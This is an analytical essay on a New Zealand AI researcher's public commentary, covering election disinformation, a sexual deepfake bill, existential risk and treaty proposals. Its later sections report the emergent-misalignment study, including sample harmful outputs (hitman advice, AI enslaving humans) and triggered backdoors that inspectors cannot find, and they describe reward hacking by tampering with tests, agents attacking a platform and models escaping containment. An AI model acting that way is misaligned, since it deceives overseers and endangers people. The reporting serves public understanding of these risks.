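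Victoria University of Wellington's *Five weeks, 4,000 Facebook posts* (2023) reports that the flood of disinformation some pundits predicted for New Zealand's 2023 election didn't arrive. After the next election, Mathias (2026) reported in *Everything we learned from a deep dive into digital advertising* that politicians had spread much less disinformation online than in 2020 or 2023.

The campaign was still negative. Victoria University of Wellington's *Election vibes and jibes* (2026), which covers 544 Facebook posts by parties and their leaders from one week in October, finds that National posted the most and campaigned more negatively than Labour. But negative posts are not necessarily false or made with AI, and the false stories about Hipkins and Luxon did not come from politicians. The record therefore supports Lensen's warnings about fake pages more than his warnings about parties.

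Strict disclosure rules can also drive platforms out of political advertising. Since October 2025 the EU has required political advertisements to disclose their sponsor, their cost and any targeting. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising there rather than comply. Jensen thinks small parties may lose most from this, because they have fewer cheap ways to reach voters. New Zealand parties rely on the same companies. Labour spent $532,800 on Google advertising alone in the three months before the election, according to Mathias's figures. A simple AI label would require much less of platforms than the European rules do, so it might not lead them to withdraw.

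Lensen would prefer more disclosure about who sees each advertisement. National ran more than 500 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in 2026, and 92 of them reached only men. The party may not have chosen that, because Meta's AI increasingly decides which users see an advertisement. An AI label wouldn't help here, since a platform can use AI to distribute an advertisement that people made without it.

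### Sexual deepfakes and the McClure bill

The case for changing the law is much stronger for sexual deepfakes, which harm the person shown even if nobody believes they are real. One gap is that, as Mudgway pointed out, the law requires the victim of an intimate visual recording to have been somewhere private.

ACT MP Laura McClure told a parliamentary committee on 22 July 2026 that police struggled to prosecute people for explicit deepfakes because they had to prove an intent to cause harm, the Otago Daily Times reported in *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026). For example, a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and sends it to his friends could say he meant it as a joke and never expected her to see it. McClure acknowledged one successful prosecution earlier in the year, but said that in some cases she knew of, the police "don't tend to take this any further".

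McClure's member's bill would widen the definition of an intimate visual recording to include images and videos manipulated with AI without the person's consent. To show how easy this is, she had made a fake nude of herself and held it up in Parliament. MPs supported the bill unanimously at its first reading in May 2026, and the committee was still hearing evidence in late July. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves for an election. Unless MPs passed this one in the last weeks before the election, the next Parliament has to vote to bring it back.

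Lensen's argument about these images is more political than Mudgway's legal one. He feared that politicians would wait for a dreadful case before acting. The unanimous vote is some evidence that he was too pessimistic, at least about this harm. The bill also fits the government's preference for amending existing law, because it closes the gap by changing a definition, without an AI Act. But McClure called it only a "first step" and asked MPs to consider a wider revision of the law, more education and possibly regulation of AI.

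### AI in study, work and daily life

The Spinoff reports that the AI Forum, an industry body for which Lensen has done survey work, puts regular use of AI for productivity at 82–87% of businesses and 69% of consumers. In 1News' *First election where many Kiwis use AI to help decide vote* (2026), a polling expert said 2026 was probably the first election in which a significant number of New Zealanders asked AI how to vote. Lensen and Geddis's proposals concern advertisements, so they would not address bad advice that a chatbot gives a voter in a private conversation.

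Lensen has welcomed the growing number of students who want to study AI. His university launched a master's degree in AI in 2021 and later added an undergraduate major. In *Andrew Lensen*, an interview on The Mike Hosking Breakfast, he said students had noticed how much AI was changing society. He added that the field was moving fast, but many of its fundamentals had been around for decades. This suggests a degree in AI won't go out of date as quickly as the products do, though Lensen directs the university's AI programme and has an interest in saying so.

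In July 2025, on RNZ's *AI business managers 'optimistic still' after Project Vend* (2025), Lensen discussed a much-reported failed trial in which Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, let Claude run a vending machine in its office. The trial was a fair test of what a model could do at the time, but it is a poor guide to the far more capable models companies sell now.

Some of his practical advice about spotting fakes has also become outdated. In February 2026 he told 1News that people could still look for clues such as wrong uniforms or garbled text. RNZ had found supposed police officers with "POPFIL" written on their backs. But he expected such clues to become unreliable, and he told readers to check whether the source was a known outlet or "some slightly weirdly named page". Six months later, Elmas used an OpenAI tool that looks for an invisible watermark to confirm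 that the pictures of Hipkins and his fiancée were fake. This method only works if the program that made the picture added a watermark, and most people scrolling through Facebook won't check for one.

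## Existential risk and a global slowdown

Lensen's comments on AI are mostly about harms that people already suffer. Since 2023 he has also commented on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He does not appear to have publicly estimated its probability.

### The Bletchley summit

In a debate before the 2023 election, the leaders of the two main parties were asked whether AI was a threat to humanity. Chris Hipkins said "potentially", and Christopher Luxon said there were "good and bad parts". In his article *Why ignoring the threat of AI puts everyone at risk* (Victoria University of Wellington, 2023), Lensen quotes both answers but doesn't give his own. The threats he then describes are job losses, disinformation, biased decisions and manipulation by foreign interests.

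A few weeks later, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and produced the Bletchley Declaration. Science Media Centre's *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023) summarises the declaration as an agreement that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity. Giulio Valentino Dalla Riva, a data scientist at the University of Canterbury, thought the declaration put much more emphasis on everyday uses of AI. New Zealand was not among the 29 signatories.

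Lensen welcomed the summit and its focus on frontier AI. But he told the Centre that many technology leaders "prefer to scaremonger around AI taking over the world in the future", and that he was much more concerned about the next five years. He named bias, discrimination and misalignment as immediate safety problems, and defined misalignment as AI behaviour out of line with society's views.

Misalignment is also central to most takeover scenarios. Lensen's definition of it covers a recruitment tool that marks down women, while people who fear a takeover use the term for a system that pursues a goal its developers never intended and resists correction. So Lensen already accepted in 2023 that developers can't reliably make AI behave as people want. He disagreed with the company leaders about which consequences to worry about first.

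### Training a model on insecure code

In January 2026 Lensen commented on an experiment that had produced misalignment in an unexpected way. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also changes the file's permissions so that anyone using the computer can read, alter or run it.

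As the researchers expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used the ordinary GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% from the original model. In one answer, the model advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. In another, it said that AI should enslave humans. The later GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models almost never did.

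Insecure code alone did not cause this. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code, say for a security lesson, did not misbehave in a similar way, and neither did a model trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters, and that training on hidden sabotage strengthens a more general tendency to cause harm. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

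Lensen's related explanation, in Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, was that similar parts of the network may be active in different kinds of misbehaviour. He admitted he wouldn't have expected training on bad code to make a model suggest murder. He concluded that developers who fine-tune models need to look for side effects and that language models need standards for testing and oversight, "including appropriate legislation". He mentioned the hitman but not the answer about enslaving humans, and he said nothing about extinction.

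He was right not to read more into it. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, whereas a takeover would require a system to pursue one persistently. They also warn that their questions may not predict whether a model could do harm in practice. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that fine-tuning on harmless data almost never has this effect, and that people with bad intentions can already make models misbehave. Simon McCallum, a computer scientist at Lensen's university, thinks something similar happened to a public chatbot. In a comment that also appeared in Mew's *AIs behaving badly*, he blames Elon Musk's attempt to retrain Grok to be less "woke" for the chatbot's racist replies in 2025, though that was not a controlled experiment.

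More important for regulation, the study also found that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when a particular trigger, such as a certain word, appears in the user's message. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could test the model for weeks and find nothing wrong. Lensen's call for careful testing is sensible, but legally required tests won't catch a fault like this unless someone can also find it inside the network.

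### What Lensen said in 2026

In June 2026 Lensen told Higgins (2026), in *'After talking to AI, I feel worse'*, that he was frustrated at letting a few big American technology companies "control our future". Higgins writes that Lensen echoed Anthropic's warning that humanity could lose control of AI, but the words that follow are about being proactive to get the benefits and minimise the harms. Lensen was objecting to those companies' control of AI rather than warning that AI could escape human control.

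Public alarm rose sharply in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on developers to slow down. RNZ's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026) outlines his plan for independent safety evaluators, common standards among companies and international cooperation. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said they shared Amodei's concerns. US President Donald Trump dismissed the criticism of AI as a "sick conspiracy".

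In the comments that Tribe gathered, Lensen replied that he would "love to see" a global agreement to slow AI development. He described two polarised views, one that AI will make humans extinct and the other that it is all hype, and accepted neither. He advised people to be "a bit sceptical" of technology oligarchs, who might be spreading the extinction story for marketing, for economic gain or to keep out new competitors. He also wanted New Zealand to set up an AI institute to prepare the country for existing harms and for "emerging or existential ones".

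Lensen's emphasis has changed more than his position since 2023. He said then that he was *more* concerned about the next five years, which made an AI takeover a lesser concern but didn't rule it out. He distrusted company leaders' motives then and still does. But his support for a slowdown is new, as is his wish for a public body to prepare for existential harms.

Neither addition shows how likely he thinks extinction is. The Centre had asked whether a global agreement was achievable, and he answered without explaining why he wanted one. He might want a slowdown for other reasons, such as protecting jobs or giving lawmakers time to catch up. In the same answer he called climate change an existential risk, so he may use the term for any very serious threat.

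### The case for putting takeover first

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). His worry begins with developers training models by rewarding high scores. An AI agent told to make a faulty program pass a set of tests can either repair the program or tamper with the tests. Both earn full marks unless the grader notices the tampering, so training can strengthen cheating along with skill.

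More capable models can cheat in ways that people are less likely to notice. In *Should we really be worried about AI ending humankind?*, Gleason (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also worries that AI may start building its own successors sooner than expected, and that humans could then lose control. A system trained to score highly might also come to treat human control as an obstacle. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event as Christiano that people do not know how to control a superintelligent system.

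Events in 2026 made the early steps of this argument much harder to dismiss. In July some 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. This is close to what Christiano's argument predicts. Gleason lists other cases in which models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot attacked outside organisations or escaped containment.

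The last step remains the weakest, because breaking into a company is far easier than defeating every human attempt to regain control. John Steidley of the nonprofit Palisade Research told RNZ that the July attack did not severely harm anyone, but he still thinks it was a red flag. People who put takeover risk first can also reply that waiting for proof makes no sense, because nobody could correct the mistake after a successful takeover.

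Their estimates are not easy to compare:

| Person | Year | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | "High risk" | AI takeover | Three years |

These are personal judgements, since there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. Other experts disagree altogether. In October 2025, before the attacks of 2026, five experts, including Snoswell, Shafiabady and Bentley, answered the question in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, and three said no.

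The shorter forecasts are a problem for Lensen's 2023 argument. He contrasted a takeover at some future time with harms over the next five years, a period that ends in November 2028. Christiano's three-year forecast ends only a year later. If Christiano is right, takeover is now a near-term risk too, and Lensen needs a different reason to rank it below the other harms.

### The case for putting present harms first

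Mudgway, who co-wrote the open letter, offers such a reason. Mitchell (2026) reports in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* that Mudgway separates slowing the development of AI from regulating the harms it already enables, and warns against centring the safety debate on frontier models. Sexual deepfakes already hurt people, mostly women and girls, and would continue to even if models stopped improving. New Zealand's Parliament can also act against deepfakes, whereas it has almost no power over what a laboratory in California trains.

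Other critics think talk of extinction is harmful. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that it diverts attention from human choices by falsely suggesting that the machine will cause the problems. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher formerly at Google, calls it a distraction from job losses and climate change.

Mudgway's point about certainty and power is strong. The claim that extinction risk is a distraction needs evidence that attention to it reduces action on present harms, and New Zealand is a small counterexample. In 2023, AI company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and three years later MPs still backed the McClure bill on sexual deepfakes.

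However, the two kinds of risk need different rules. Lensen's preferred law mostly covers how people in New Zealand use AI. The Hugging Face attack happened during a company's own tests, so such a law would not have covered it, and an institute in Wellington could not have stopped it. Lensen acknowledges that New Zealand can't directly control what happens overseas. His domestic programme therefore addresses Mudgway's concerns well but does little about Christiano's beyond giving the country a voice in international talks.

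### Who gains from alarm

Other commentators share Lensen's suspicion of company leaders. The writer Cory Doctorow argues that repeating stories about the dangers of AI products helps the companies raise capital. In 2023 Albert Bifet, who directs an AI institute at the University of Waikato, told the Science Media Centre that Hinton and another prominent researcher, Yoshua Bengio, might inadvertently be helping companies that wanted to ban open models to protect their business. Jeremy Moses, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, noted that much of the language of existential risk came from people with a vested interest in the technology.

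All this affects how far to trust the leaders, but not whether they are right. An electrician who says a house's wiring is dangerous will earn money from the repair, which is a reason to get a second opinion but not to conclude that the wiring is safe.

Independent opinions on AI exist. Coxon gave up a job before speaking out. Betley and colleagues mostly work at nonprofits and universities and declare no competing interests, although OpenAI gave them computing credits. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what Altman stands to gain from talking about danger. Companies also have a reason to avoid raising alarm, because calling their own products a threat to humanity invites lawsuits and strict laws.

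Lensen's argument is stronger against particular remedies. A slowdown that froze the current ranking of companies would benefit the leading ones, as would safety rules so expensive that only they could comply. Lensen has a commercial interest in regulation too, which is likewise a reason to check his arguments but doesn't refute them.

### A treaty or an alliance of middle powers

Lensen would like a global agreement but finds it "really hard to see in the current geopolitical environment". He compared the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, with the Paris Agreement of 2015, which aimed to keep global warming to 1.5°C. He said the Montreal Protocol succeeded because there was a clear alternative to the chemicals and acting cost much less, whereas the world had missed the Paris target.

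Lensen thinks AI is more like climate change than ozone depletion. A government that gives up more capable AI has no obvious substitute for it, and fears that its rivals will carry on. Trump has said that America must "win" against China. But Lensen doesn't mention that a handful of companies build frontier models, much as a fairly small number of manufacturers made the ozone-destroying chemicals. They are easier to monitor than the billions of people who burn fossil fuels.

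Mudgway also expects a treaty to be difficult, but points out that countries agreed to limit nuclear technology in similarly tense times. Those agreements relied on inspectors who could count missiles and measure nuclear material. Inspectors could find a large data centre, but would have more trouble telling what its computers were training. Kevin Shedlock, a computing lecturer at Lensen's university, thinks it is too late to go back.

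Lensen said the closest things AI has to such treaties are the Bletchley Declaration and the later summits in Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025). He compared them to the annual UN climate conferences and said they hadn't brought systemic change. He wants New Zealand to rebuild its moral leadership and join with other middle powers, countries with some influence that are not superpowers. He took the idea from Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's speech at Davos in 2026.

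Moral leadership won't slow a company in California or Beijing unless the alliance also has something the company needs. A large group of countries could set shared conditions for selling AI in their markets, which New Zealand is too small to do alone. If the Netherlands joined, the alliance could also have leverage through ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Lensen did not say which countries he had in mind or what they should demand.

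### A second Christchurch Call

Lensen had made a more detailed proposal in April 2026, in the article on a new Christchurch Call that he wrote with three other academics. The original Call followed the attacks of March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and livestreamed the shooting on Facebook. Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a meeting in Paris where governments and technology companies made voluntary commitments to remove terrorist and violent extremist content from the internet.

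Lensen, Plaut and colleagues believe a small country can get governments and companies to agree on shared standards. They want New Zealand and like-minded countries to press AI companies for watermarks on AI-made content, mandatory human oversight, bias audits and standards for reporting environmental impact. They also expect local companies to benefit from a national reputation for responsible AI. They don't discuss extinction, and none of their proposals would slow the development of frontier models.

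They do discuss war at some length. AI helped identify bombing targets in the US-Israeli war on Iran. Before the war, the US Department of War pressed AI companies to allow wide military use of their systems. Anthropic sought limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the department sidelined the company. OpenAI agreed to broad "lawful" military use, and users reportedly deleted ChatGPT at three times the usual rate. New Zealand's defence ministry was considering its own approach, and Parliament was divided.

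Yet Lensen and colleagues make no specific demand about military AI. They don't propose a ban on autonomous weapons or say what New Zealand's own forces should be allowed to do. They also don't apply human oversight to the choice of targets, though it could cover that. The Christchurch Call is also a poor model here. Hardly any government or company wanted to defend a live broadcast of a massacre, so they could agree to remove it. Governments buy military AI, and the most powerful of them was pressing companies to drop their limits.
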